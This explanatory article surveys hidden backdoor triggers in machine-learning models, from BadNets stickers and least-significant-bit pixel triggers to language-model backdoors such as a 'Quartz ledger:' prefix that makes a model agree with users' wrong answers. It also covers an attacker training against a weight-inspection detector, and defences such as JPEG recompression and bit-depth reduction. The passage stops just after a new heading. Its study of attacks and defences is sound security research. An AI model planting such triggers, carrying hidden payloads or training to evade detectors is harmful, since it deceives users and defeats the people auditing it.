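# Hidden backdoor triggers: image bits, invisible characters, code comments, whitespace and metadata

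## Backdoors, triggers and the observers they are hidden from

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. The feature of the input that activates this behaviour is the trigger. The payload is what the model then does, such as mislabelling a picture or writing insecure code. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

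The first triggers were things anyone could see, such as a sticker on a road sign. Researchers have since put triggers where people seldom look: the lowest bit of a pixel value, characters that a screen does not display, the comments and spacing of a program, a file's metadata, and even the length of the input. These are all called hidden or invisible triggers, but what those terms mean depends on who is looking and what they are looking at.

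### The sticker on the stop sign

Training a large network takes more computing power than most users own, so many of them send the job to an outside company, or download a finished model and adapt it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, asked how a dishonest supplier could exploit this arrangement. In their scenario, the user tests the model's accuracy on examples the supplier never sees and rejects any model that scores below a set figure. The supplier therefore has to return a network that passes this test but fails when the input contains a chosen trigger.

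BadNets first tested its attack on handwritten digits. The attacker added copies of the training images, each with a single bright pixel in the bottom right-hand corner and a wrong label. The resulting network's error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's. On digits with the bright pixel, it gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

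The next experiment used road signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. When tested on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck to it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

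The average accuracies make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. When the trigger was a small picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a user who checked each class separately might well have become suspicious. But the user's held-back examples contain no triggers, so a good score on them doesn't show how the model behaves when a trigger appears.

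### How training plants a backdoor

The standard recipe has hardly changed since. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, write it down in the notation now in common use. Begin with clean pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y the right answer. A trigger function T takes an input and returns the same input with the trigger in it. The attacker picks some clean inputs, applies T, and pairs each result with a target answer t, which gives poisoned pairs (T(x), t). The model's owner then trains on both sets together, looking for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

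total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean pairs + Σ L(f(T(x)), t) over the poisoned pairs

Here f is the model and L measures how far its answer is from the one in the data. The owner trains the model in the usual way. The model makes the first part of the sum small by learning the ordinary task, and the second part small by learning that the trigger overrides everything else. If both parts are small, f(x) is close to y on clean inputs and f(T(x)) equals t on triggered ones.

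The same method works on text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user had suggested a wrong city. Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question in a fraction of the training examples and changed the answer in those examples to match the user's guess. After training, the models still corrected mistaken users unless the question opened with those two words.

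Most definitions of a backdoor are still shaped by image classification. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify inputs containing a trigger, which is too narrow for a model that writes prose or code. Not every attack adds triggers to the training data and changes the labels, either. An attacker who controls the whole training process can alter the weights directly. One who controls only some of the data may be unable to change the labels, and may prefer to keep the trigger out of the data. In all these cases, the attacker plants a behaviour that a particular condition activates.

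### Three numbers

Papers on backdoors report three numbers, which Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) define carefully in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. Their example is an animal classifier that labels any image containing a golden star as a dog. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the classifier recognises ten kinds of animal and has 9,900 clean training pictures, 990 of each kind. An attacker adds 100 pictures of animals other than dogs, each with a star and the label "dog".

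The poisoning rate is 100 out of 10,000 training examples, or 1%. Within the dog class, it is 100 out of 1,090, or about 9%. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports one without its base can mislead readers about the share of poisoned data by a factor of about nine.

Suppose we now test the model on 1,000 new pictures, 100 of each kind. Without the star it names 940 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. If a model trained without the backdoor scores 94.5%, the backdoor has lowered accuracy by only half a point, which nobody will notice. Next, we add the star to the 900 pictures that do not show dogs. The model calls 855 of them dogs, an attack success rate (ASR) of 95%. Guo and colleagues leave the target class out of this count. Real dogs would be labelled "dog" anyway, so if they were included, a star that had no effect would still score nearly 10%.

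For large language models, even a well-defined poisoning rate can mislead. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and so had a poisoning rate more than 20 times lower. On this evidence, the number of documents an attacker can poison is a better measure of risk than whether the attacker could control even 0.1% of the data.

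### What an attacker can hide

An attacker may want to hide the trigger when someone uses the model, the poisoned examples in the training set, or the payload in the output. Hiding one of these also hides the others less often than the word "invisible" suggests.

*BadNets* conceals very little. The sticker is in plain view on the sign, and each poisoned training image shows a stop sign with the sticker, labeled "speed limit". *Sleeper Agent* (2021) notes that anyone who inspects the data can spot such images because they are mislabeled and contain a visible trigger.

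*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that aims to hide the poisoned examples but leaves the trigger visible. It exploits the difference between how a picture looks to a person and how a network represents it internally. The attacker takes a picture from the target class and changes its pixels, within a tight limit, until the network's internal features for it resemble those of a picture from another class with the trigger patch pasted on. The altered picture still looks like an ordinary picture of the target class, and its label is correct. A model trained on such pictures comes to associate the patch with the target class, even though the patch appears in none of them.

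In Saha and colleagues' experiments, the attacker triggered the backdoor by pasting a patch covering less than 2% of the image at a random spot, and accuracy on the patched images dropped from 98% to 40%. The attack therefore fails fairly often, and the patch is visible when it is used. Saha and colleagues accept this because they think a trigger's ease of use matters more than its invisibility. They added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class and call this a poisoning rate of 12.5% of the target data, but it is 11% of the enlarged class and about 6% of the whole two-class training set. They fine-tuned an existing model, which is easier to attack, and *Sleeper Agent* later extended the idea to networks trained from scratch.

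In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) hid the trigger, in one version by writing it into the lowest bits of the pixel values, where the eye does not register it. But they also relabelled the poisoned images to the target class, so a person who compares each picture with its label can find those images without seeing the trigger.

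Payloads also differ in how easy they are to notice. A car that drives through a stop sign is hard to overlook, but a language model's payload can be subtler. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists backdoors that make a model comply with any harmful request, tilt the sentiment of what it writes, or produce exploitable code. Anyone who reads the answer will notice the first kind, but many readers could miss a slightly warmer tone towards one company or a security hole in a working program. Khilar's payload is also easy to miss, since a user who sees a model agree with a wrong guess will probably put it down to an ordinary error.

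The payload can also be missing from the training data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a language model to behave like the good Terminator of the film sequels. The model turns malevolent when it is told that the year is 1984, the year the original film came out. A reviewer who searches the training data for bad behaviour will not find any. The researchers say that they tested neither data filters nor backdoor detectors, so it is unclear whether such data would get past real defences.

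### Four observers

| Observer | What it examines | What tends to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| A person looking | Training examples, inputs and outputs as a screen displays them | Differences too small to see, characters with no visible form, anything in a set too large to read |
| A pattern-matching detector | Text, code or bytes, checked against a list of known strings, constructs or signatures | Whatever nobody has listed yet |
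| A statistical test on data | How each training example sits among the rest, often by a model's internal features | Poisoned examples that are few, or that resemble clean ones on the features measured |
| An inspection of the trained model | Weights, internal activity, or the model's answers to inputs found by search | Triggers unlike those the method assumes, and attackers who train against the method |

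Not everyone can use all four. Guo and colleagues distinguish the party who trains a model, and can inspect the training set, from the customer who receives the finished model. The customer can observe inputs and outputs, and sometimes inspect the weights, but has no training data to test. The customer may therefore be unable to detect an attack that a trainer would catch quickly.

Whether an observer can see a trigger also depends on when they look. Guo and colleagues describe an attack that exploits the automatic resizing of images before training. A person who browses the training set at full size sees a normal picture of a bird, but the trigger appears once the software shrinks the picture to the network's input size.

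People and software also miss different things. Li and colleagues point out that overwriting the lowest bits of an image disturbs their natural distribution, which software can detect and a person cannot. Their attack relies on this, because the network has to detect the trigger too. Saha and colleagues built their poisoned images to sit among other images in the network's feature space. Unsurprisingly, when they ran a statistical test that relies on poisoned and clean examples forming separate clusters there, it missed most of the poison. NIST judges more broadly that statistical cleaning of training data works better when the attacker controls a large share of it, and worse against stealthy attacks.

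Inspecting the finished model has sometimes worked well. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit network that responded specifically to the trigger. The network had passed its accuracy check, but anyone who plotted those filters could have seen them. Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect with its base model, uses a handful of clean fine-tuned models to establish what normal changes look like, and ranks every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary by how unusually the weights' response to it has changed. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, across two model families, the top token was part of the real trigger.

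Khilar then took the attacker's role and added the method's own score to the training loss as a penalty. Recovery fell to zero, with ASR still at 1.00 and clean accuracy unchanged. In all eight models trained this way, however, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, and only the rule for combining the places failed to recover it. A somewhat different procedure using the same numbers might therefore have caught the backdoor. Khilar also cites cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, no efficient auditor can detect a backdoor from the parameters. Those proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, which gives more control than slipping examples into a training set.

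### What is not a backdoor

The press and some papers confuse backdoors with several other attacks that make a model misbehave on special inputs or hide something inside it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker has to search for an alteration that works on the model as it is, whereas a backdoor attacker picks a trigger first and uses training to make it work. The 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, distinguishes the two by whether the model itself is compromised. In their road-sign experiment where the trigger sends a sign to a random wrong class, the yellow square lowered the honestly trained network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covered part of the sign, and the backdoored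 network's from 86.4% to 1.3%. The two techniques can be combined. Guo and colleagues describe researchers who computed an adversarial alteration and then used it as the trigger in poisoned training data, which is a backdoor because the attacker changed the model.

Prompt injection, which hides instructions in a prompt, needs no access to training either. The attacker places text where the model will read it, perhaps in a web page or an email, telling it to do something its user did not ask for. Vassilev, in slides for NIST, classes poisoning as a training-time attack and instructing the model to give wrong answers as an inference-time attack, made while the model is in use. An injected instruction works through its meaning, so it may well work on many different models. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" contains no instruction, and to a model without Khilar's poisoned training it would be two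 stray words at the start of a question. An investigator with a suspicious input could therefore try it on a trusted copy of the base model. If that copy misbehaves in the same way, the cause is probably not a backdoor.

Malware stored in model weights is even less like a backdoor trigger. *EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021) overwrote some of a network's parameters with the bytes of malicious programs, fitting 36.9 megabytes into a 178-megabyte image classifier while reducing its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Dozens of antivirus engines had flagged the malicious files when scanned separately, but none flagged the model containing them, which shows that pattern-matching detectors can miss malware stored this way. The classifier still works normally, and no image shown to it activates the malware. A separate program already on the victim's machine has to extract the bytes and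 run them.

*Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of malware hidden in images and models, describes some schemes that release a stored program only when the network's output contains a particular pattern. An input can therefore cause the program to be released, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. The harm still comes from the released program, and a defender would look for the code that extracts it.

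## Least-significant-bit triggers in images, including Pixdoor

A computer stores each pixel of a colour picture as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Each number has eight binary digits, so 142 is stored as 10001110. Changing the last digit to 1 gives 10001111, or 143. This brightens that colour in the pixel by one level out of 256, which nobody looking at the picture will notice.

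That last digit is the least significant bit (LSB), and the lowest bits of all the pixels form the lowest bit plane. To hide text there, a sender converts it to bits and overwrites the lowest bit of each pixel, in order, with the next bit of the text. A recipient who knows where to look can read it back. An attacker planting a backdoor doesn't need a recipient, because the network only has to learn to associate these particular bits with the target label.

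### How much the picture changes

Suppose the attacker overwrites the lowest k bits of every value. Those bits hold a number between 0 and 2^k − 1. Treat the old number and the new one as random and independent, with every value equally likely. Each then has a variance of (4^k − 1)/12. Variances of independent numbers add, so the average squared change, or mean squared error (MSE), is

MSE = 2 × (4^k − 1)/12 = (4^k − 1)/6

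For k = 1 this gives 0.5, because half the time the new bit equals the old one and the error is 0, and the other half the value changes by 1.

Engineers usually convert the error into a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares it with the largest value a pixel can take:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The unit is the decibel (dB). A higher figure means a closer copy, and ten decibels more means a tenth of the squared error.

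| Bits overwritten | Largest possible change | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 51.1 dB |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 44.2 dB |
| 3 | 7 | 10.5 | 37.9 dB |
| 4 | 15 | 42.5 | 31.8 dB |

*LBP-LSB Co-Optimisation for Dynamic Unseen Backdoor Attacks* (Luo, Li and Peng, 2025) uses a common rule of thumb for such figures, that distortion is virtually imperceptible above 40 dB and minor between 30 and 40 dB. By that rule, an attacker can overwrite two whole bit planes without anyone noticing, but not four.

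The formula assumes that the lowest bits looked random before the attacker changed them. This is roughly true of a noisy photograph, but not of a handwritten digit on a black background, where every background pixel is 0. This difference greatly affects what a network can learn.

### "Apple", a hundred times

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used the word "Apple" repeated 100 times (500 characters) as the trigger. They retrained working classifiers on a mixture of clean and poisoned images. For each backdoor, the attacker hid the text in some images from one source class, say stop signs, and relabelled them as one target class, say speed-limit signs.

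They tested this on three standard datasets of small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, 32 pixels square. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes.

With ten digits there are 90 ways to choose a source and a different target, and Li and colleagues trained a backdoored network for each. Many of these attacks worked well, but ASR was only 68.22% when the attacker wanted a 2 read as a 6. The largest drop in clean accuracy was from 99.5% to 96.19%, which a careful user might notice on such an easy task. Li and colleagues suggest that some pairs of classes are further apart inside the network, which makes it harder for a small signal to move an image from one class to the other. On CIFAR-10, they report high ASR for all 90 pairs.

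The traffic-sign experiment is more informative because Li and colleagues also trained a control group of networks on images with the same kind of false labels but no hidden text.

| Source and target | Clean accuracy with hidden text | ASR with hidden text | Clean accuracy, false labels only | ASR, false labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign to speed limit | 96.78% | 92.59% | 97.32% | 0.00% |
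| Warning to stop sign | 97.26% | 98.89% | 97.53% | 2.05% |
| Speed limit to warning | 96.83% | 96.41% | 97.02% | 0.00% |

So the false labels alone had almost no effect. The network was responding to the hidden bits, and learning to do so reduced its clean accuracy by about half a percentage point at most.

In another experiment, they planted 43 different triggers in one traffic-sign network, each tied to a different class. The network gave the matching label 91% of the time on average, and its clean accuracy was 92.35%. It could hardly have matched triggers to labels so often if it had only learned to detect that something was wrong with the lowest bits, whatever the text.

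The attack needed a larger share of poisoned images on the traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 4% of the source class gave an ASR of 96.6%. That is about 200 of the class's 5,000 training images, or 0.4% of the whole training set. On the traffic signs, reaching an ASR of 95% required poisoning 22% of the source class.

In *BadNets*, a Post-it note on a real traffic sign triggered the backdoor when the sign was photographed. A least-significant-bit trigger can't be placed on a physical sign, because the bit exists only after a camera has converted the scene into numbers, and camera noise would swamp a difference that small. The attacker has to alter the image file between the camera and the classifier, which is plausible when users upload pictures to an online service but much less so inside a car. The experiment is therefore further from a real street attack than its use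 of traffic signs suggests.

### Does the message fit in the lowest bit?

Each character takes eight bits, so 500 characters make 4,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives only 3,072 lowest bits. According to Li and colleagues, the program then returns to the start of the image and writes the remaining 928 bits into the second-lowest plane, so the trigger no longer changes only the lowest bits. A change in the second-lowest plane moves a value by 2. By the reasoning above, the average error is then about 1.1 and the PSNR just under 48 dB, so the change is still far too small to see.

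This affects how to interpret their most striking result. With a text of 200 characters, the network needed 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, to learn the trigger. With 600 characters it needed 11. The shorter text has 1,600 bits and fills about half of the lowest plane, while the longer one has 4,800, enough to fill the lowest plane and more than half of the next. The trigger that the network learned quickly was therefore not confined to the lowest bit. Some of the improvement must come from the longer text covering more pixels, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of using a higher bit.

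The paper does not explain how a 4,000-bit message would fit in an MNIST digit. An MNIST image has one grey value per pixel, so each bit plane holds only 784 bits, and the message would fill five planes and run into a sixth. Li and colleagues set a limit of four planes, enough for only 392 characters, because they consider the difference too obvious beyond that. Either the program cut the text short, or it broke the limit, or the images were not stored as 784 grey values. Converting the digits to three colour channels, for instance, would triple the space and let the message fit within two planes. Changes to five or six of the eight bits seem unlikely, because the paper reports near-perfect similarity scores for the digits.

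The Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS) aligns two images and compares their brightness, contrast and structure region by region. Identical images score 1. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a network trained on photographs and measures the distance between the internal features the network produces for each. Identical images score 0. The hidden text had a PASS of 0.9994 on the digits and 0.9997 on both the photographs and the traffic signs. A visible four-pixel pattern of the kind used in *BadNets* scored between 0.96 and 0.98. On CIFAR-10, the LPIPS distance was 0.00014 for the hidden text and 0.0238 for the visible pattern.

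Software computed both scores, and Li and colleagues report no test with human viewers, though people are unlikely to detect changes this small better than the formulas do. The LPIPS score comes from a neural network that hardly responded to the hidden text, so evidently not every neural network picks up the trigger. The backdoored classifiers responded to it because their training rewarded them for doing so.

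The hidden text took longer to learn than the visible pattern from *BadNets*. With 10% of the source class poisoned, networks trained on MNIST learned to classify a 4 as a 7 in 5 epochs using the pattern and 20 using the text. Success rates were similar, at 99.19% for the pattern and 98.17% for the text. *BadNets*' other trigger, a single bright pixel, was harder to learn than either, taking 80 epochs with half of the source class poisoned. A faint signal spread over hundreds of pixels can be easier for a network to learn than a strong one confined to a single pixel.

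### Flipping bits instead of writing them

An attacker can edit pixel values without hiding a message in them. *Pixdoor* (Arshad, Asghar and colleagues, 2021) presented a backdoor attack in "pixel space", meaning that the attacker changes pixel values directly rather than, for example, the frequencies that make up an image. The simplest such change to the lowest bit is inversion, which turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0.

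Inverting the least significant bits changes every value by exactly one, so the MSE is 1 and the PSNR is 48.1 dB. The squared error is twice that of writing random bits, because a random bit matches the old one half the time. Whether the larger change is easier to learn depends almost entirely on the picture.

In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0, and inverting the least significant bit changes it to 1. If 600 of the 784 pixels are black, the sum of the background values rises from 0 to 600. Two fully white pixels add up to only 510, and the network in *BadNets* learned its trigger from a single bright pixel. A network that sums over the background could easily detect such a shift. A defender could also detect it easily, by counting how many pixels are exactly 0.

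In a photograph the pixel values are spread out, and inverting the lowest bit swaps them within fixed pairs, 2k with 2k + 1. A pixel at 142 goes to 143, and a pixel at 143 goes to 142. About as many pixels go up as go down, so the average brightness hardly changes. If the lowest bits of a photograph were as random as coin tosses, the inverted bits would be too. The inverted image would then be just as likely a photograph as the original, and no network or statistical test could identify which one had been inverted.

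The lowest bits of real photographs retain some order, and a network can learn to detect inversion only from that order. For example, a patch of sky that brightens evenly from left to right might have the pixel values 141, 142, 143, 144. Inversion changes them to 140, 143, 142, 145, so steps of +1, +1, +1 become +3, −1, +3. This zigzag is quite regular over a large smooth area, but it disappears in the noise over grass or gravel, where neighbouring pixels differ by ten or twenty anyway. Inversion is also detectable in overexposed areas, because 255 always becomes 254.

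A fixed message does not depend on such leftovers because it puts the same bits at the same positions in every poisoned image. A network can therefore combine faint evidence from thousands of positions, whatever the picture shows. But anyone who compares the lowest bits of the poisoned images position by position will find the same bits in all of them.

A regular pattern can be easier still to learn at the same distortion. *L-RED* (2020), a paper on detecting imperceptible backdoors, tested one on CIFAR-10 that changes a single pixel in every 2 × 2 square by two steps out of 255, in all three colours. A quarter of the values change by 2, so the MSE is 1, the same as for inversion. But the changed pixels form a regular grid, and their values all change in the same direction. If you subtract from each changed pixel the average of its three neighbours in the square, then add up the results over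 the image's 256 squares, the pattern accumulates while the picture's own detail largely cancels. Convolutional networks compute sums of this kind in their first layers. For inversion in a photograph, the same sum is close to zero. The two triggers have the same PSNR, so PSNR is not a good guide to how easily a network will learn a trigger.

Some experimental evidence supports the difference between digits and photographs. In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) added a faint fixed pattern to training images. On MNIST, 10 poisoned images were enough for an ASR of nearly 100% with no loss of clean accuracy. The researchers attributed this to the digits' simple shapes and clean backgrounds, which even a tiny change affects. The attack worked less well on the photographs of CIFAR-10. The network learned the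 backdoor at first, but its accuracy dropped by roughly 8% after a few more rounds of training on poisoned images. That network was also much deeper than the one used for the digits, so the background may not fully explain the difference. The researchers also used a fixed pattern rather than inversion, and inversion should be harder to learn on photographs. A good result for a low-bit trigger on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that the same trigger would work on ordinary pictures.

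### Four bits in a moving patch

Detectors that look for fixed positions can find a message that always sits in the same place. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues move the trigger from image to image. Their method first converts a small trigger picture into a texture map using local binary patterns (LBP). For each pixel, LBP produces an eight-bit code by writing 1 for each of the eight neighbours that is at least as bright as that pixel and 0 for each that is darker. Flat areas, edges and corners produce different codes.

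The program keeps the upper four bits of each code and writes them over the lower four bits of the pixels in a square patch. On CIFAR-10 the patch measures 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the image. A pseudo-random number generator, seeded with a number derived from the image, sets the patch's position. The position therefore looks arbitrary across the training set but is always the same for a given image.

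With 10% of the training set poisoned, the reported ASR on CIFAR-10 is 99.43%, or 99.38% averaged over five runs. Clean accuracy was 93.17%, against 93.90% for a model without a backdoor. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, ASR was just over 98%. The attack needs a high poisoning rate. ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 98.44% with 5% of the training set poisoned, but fell to 7.12% with 2%. Luo and colleagues describe the attack as robust to different poisoning rates, which is true only from 5% upwards. On CIFAR-10, a 5% rate means 2,500 mislabelled images, and someone who checked the labels of 100 randomly chosen images would find about five of them on average.

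Luo and colleagues also varied the number of bits, and this is the most useful measurement in the paper:

| Bits overwritten | ASR on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Structural similarity (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.82% | 80.11% | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 9.12% | 78.87% | 0.9987 |
| 3 | 98.16% | 91.72% | 0.9945 |
| 4 | 99.38% | 93.17% | 0.9804 |

The backdoor failed with one or two bits. The lower clean accuracy in those rows is consistent with this, because if a network can't detect what distinguishes the poisoned images, a tenth of its training set just has wrong labels, which makes it less accurate on clean images. Li and colleagues did train a network to recognize a text that stayed within the lowest plane, but their text was in a fixed position and they trained for 300 epochs. Here the patch moved and training lasted 100 epochs. Luo and colleagues compared fixed and moving patches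 only with four bits, where both work, so their results don't show whether a single bit would have been enough in a fixed position.

"Low-order bits" would describe this trigger more accurately than "least significant bit". It uses four of the eight bits in each value, which can shift a pixel by as much as 15 steps, and the version that changes only the least significant bit doesn't work. Li and colleagues expected the change to become dramatic at exactly four bits. Calling the trigger "invisible" is also a little generous. The reported PSNR of 36.23 dB falls in the paper's own range for minor distortion, and it is an average over the whole image, though the attacker changes only a quarter of it. Within the patch, the PSNR is about 30 dB. Most people would probably miss the patch on a busy picture 32 pixels wide, but they might see a square of faint grain on a plain sky.

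### Two defences that may not have been working

Luo and colleagues report that their attack withstood two published defences in tests, but the numbers suggest a less favourable view of both the attack and the defences.

D-BR looks for training images whose internal features are sensitive to transformations of the image, then retrains the model to remove the backdoor. After this treatment, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 85.94%, but clean accuracy had fallen to 11.75%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. A model that labeled every image as an airplane, the target class, would have a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 100%, and the treated model seems to have been close to that state. The pattern is the same on Tiny-ImageNet, with an ASR of 98.74% and a clean accuracy of 0.70%, where guessing scores 0.5%. Both models had become too inaccurate to use, and a high ASR in such a model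 does not show that the trigger survived.

The same problem affects the claim that texture coding and random placement reinforce each other. Versions with only one of the two had an ASR of about 7% after D-BR on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.94% for the full method. Luo and colleagues conclude that the combination resists the defence, but they do not give the clean accuracy of the two partial versions after treatment. Without it, one cannot tell whether D-BR removed the backdoor or the model broke in a different way.

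SPECTRE, a statistical test on training images' internal features, flagged 298 of the 5,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 (5.96%) and 7,202 of the 45,000 clean ones (16%). The total is exactly 7,500 images, or 15% of the training set. The totals for the other four attacks in the comparison are also exactly 7,500, so the test was evidently flagging a fixed quota. A random draw of 7,500 images would have included about 750 poisoned ones, so the test did worse than chance. Deleting everything it flagged would have raised the poisoned share of the training set from 10% to about 11%.

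SPECTRE also did badly against *BadNets*' plainly visible patch, a white square in the corner, so the hidden trigger may not explain this result. It found 9.66% of the images with the patch, again fewer than chance would. On Tiny-ImageNet, its counts for the LBP-LSB attack are identical to those for an attack that hides its trigger in an image's low frequencies, and differ by one image from those for a third attack. The trigger seems to have had little effect on which images SPECTRE flagged there. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether four low bits are hard to detect.

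The paper's limitations section, which is more candid than its abstract, reports that three other detectors, STRIP, SCAN and TeCo, did identify the backdoor. The patch's position changes, but its texture is always the same, and the model reacts to it consistently enough for these detectors to find the backdoor. Li and colleagues had argued, without testing it, that STRIP would fail against their own attack. STRIP disturbs an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. They reasoned that a small disturbance would destroy their trigger, so the answer would change as it does for a clean image. If they are right, a defender could also disable the trigger by slightly disturbing each input.

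### Cleaning the bits away

A defender may be able to destroy low-bit triggers without finding them, by recompressing, resizing or coarsening every image, with little effect on clean images. *Security of Visual Neural Networks*, a 2025 thesis, lists low robustness to common image transformations as one of the problems with backdoor triggers. Published success rates often don't reflect this weakness, because they come from tests that assume nothing alters the image before it reaches the model. Pasquini and Böhme (2020) point out in *Trembling triggers* that researchers had evaluated earlier attacks on face recognition with identical triggers in training and in use.

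JPEG compression is the most familiar of these treatments. The encoder splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to convert each block's 64 values into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient measures how much of one pattern the block contains, and the patterns range from a flat tone to fine stripes and checks. The encoder then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. At quality 50 on the usual scale of 1 to 100, the standard step sizes for brightness range from 10 to 121, with the coarsest rounding for fine detail.

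Like a rotation, the transform redistributes the changes but keeps their total squared size. If an attacker overwrites the lowest bit of each pixel in a grey image with a random bit, the error has a variance of 0.5 per pixel. The variance per coefficient is therefore the same, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.7. In smooth areas, many of the clean block's coefficients for fine detail are 0. A change to one of these survives the rounding only if it exceeds 5, half of the smallest step. That is seven standard deviations, so it practically never happens.

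Other coefficients happen to lie so close to a rounding boundary that a small change moves them by a whole step. This happens to about 6% of them with a step of 10, and to fewer with larger steps. Which coefficients move depends on the picture, so the message is lost. A faint average trace of a fixed message may persist across thousands of images, but a single image retains very little for a network to respond to. Colour images preserve even less, because the encoder first combines red, green and blue into one brightness value, and independent errors in the three partly cancel.

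Four-bit changes survive compression better. Their standard deviation is about 6.5, so where the step is 10 and the clean coefficient is 0, the change survives the rounding more than 40% of the time. Where the step is 50, it is still almost always erased. Compression at quality 50 would therefore remove such a trigger's fine detail but leave part of its coarse structure. Luo and colleagues also write the same four bits into red, green and blue, so blending the colours does not average them away. They say that texture coding makes the trigger more robust to disturbance, but they base this on the doubtful D-BR result rather than on tests of recompressed images.

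The argument so far applies only to low-bit triggers that behave like noise. With the inverted black background, all 64 pixels in a background block rise by 1 together, and JPEG's transform puts the whole change into the coefficient for the block's average brightness, which rises by 8. At quality 50 the step for that coefficient is 16, so the change lands exactly on the rounding boundary, and the encoder's rule for ties decides whether it survives. At quality 75 the step is 8, and the change survives intact. JPEG is therefore least certain to remove the trigger that is easiest to learn on digits.

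When software halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 square of pixels, the error from a random one-bit message drops from a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.35. The software then rounds the averages to whole numbers. I estimate that about a quarter of the new pixels would differ by one step from those of the clean image, compared with half before resizing.

That figure comes from counting the ways four such changes can add up, not from an experiment. Resizing weakens a fixed message and scrambles its layout, but doesn't reliably erase it. A four-bit trigger keeps an error of about 3 steps per pixel, and the inverted black background is unchanged, since the average of four 1s is 1. The resizing method also matters, because some software shrinks a picture by keeping one pixel in four, and those pixels still have their hidden bits.

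Reducing the bit depth is the only one of these treatments with a guarantee. If the defender sets the lowest k bits of every value to 0, a clean image and the same image with a trigger in those bits become identical, so no network can distinguish them. Clearing one bit removes an inversion or a one-bit message and distorts the image no more than the attack did. Removing the 500-character text in a CIFAR-10 image requires clearing two bits. Removing the LBP-LSB trigger requires clearing four, which leaves 16 levels per colour, few enough that smooth skies show visible bands. How much this affects a classifier's accuracy depends on its task, so the defender should measure it.

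The guarantee holds only if the lower four bits are cut off rather than rounded. Rounding each value to the nearest multiple of 16 changes 135 to 128 but 136 to 144, even though the two values differ only in their lower four bits. A trigger in those bits can therefore still affect the result.

Images can be cleaned before training, when the model is in use, or both. Cleaning the training set prevents the network from learning the trigger, although the false labels remain. The outcome may be similar to that of Li and colleagues' control group, in which networks were trained on false labels without hidden text. Their ASR was between 0% and about 2%, and clean accuracy stayed around 97%. A customer who receives a finished model can clean only the inputs. The backdoor remains in the weights, so the protection lasts only as long as every image is cleaned.

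Cleaning also fails if the treatment is itself the trigger. *Everyone Can Attack* (2023) describes a backdoor that lossy compression activates, so a defender who recompressed every input could switch it on. Other attackers have used a reduced number of colours as the trigger.

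## Image triggers made by colour reduction, compression or a trained encoder

A backdoor trigger can be an operation on the whole picture, such as colour reduction or recompression, as well as something added to the picture, such as a sticker. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) describes both kinds with a trigger function T, which can be any operation that works on every image. A sticker is the special case in which T replaces some of the pixels, and a fixed pattern δ is the special case in which T(x) = x + δ for an image x.

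The residual is the difference between the triggered image and the original, T(x) − x. If T is an operation such as rounding, the residual depends on the picture, so the poisoned images share only a property, such as having few colours, rather than a common patch or message.

### Thirty-two levels of each colour

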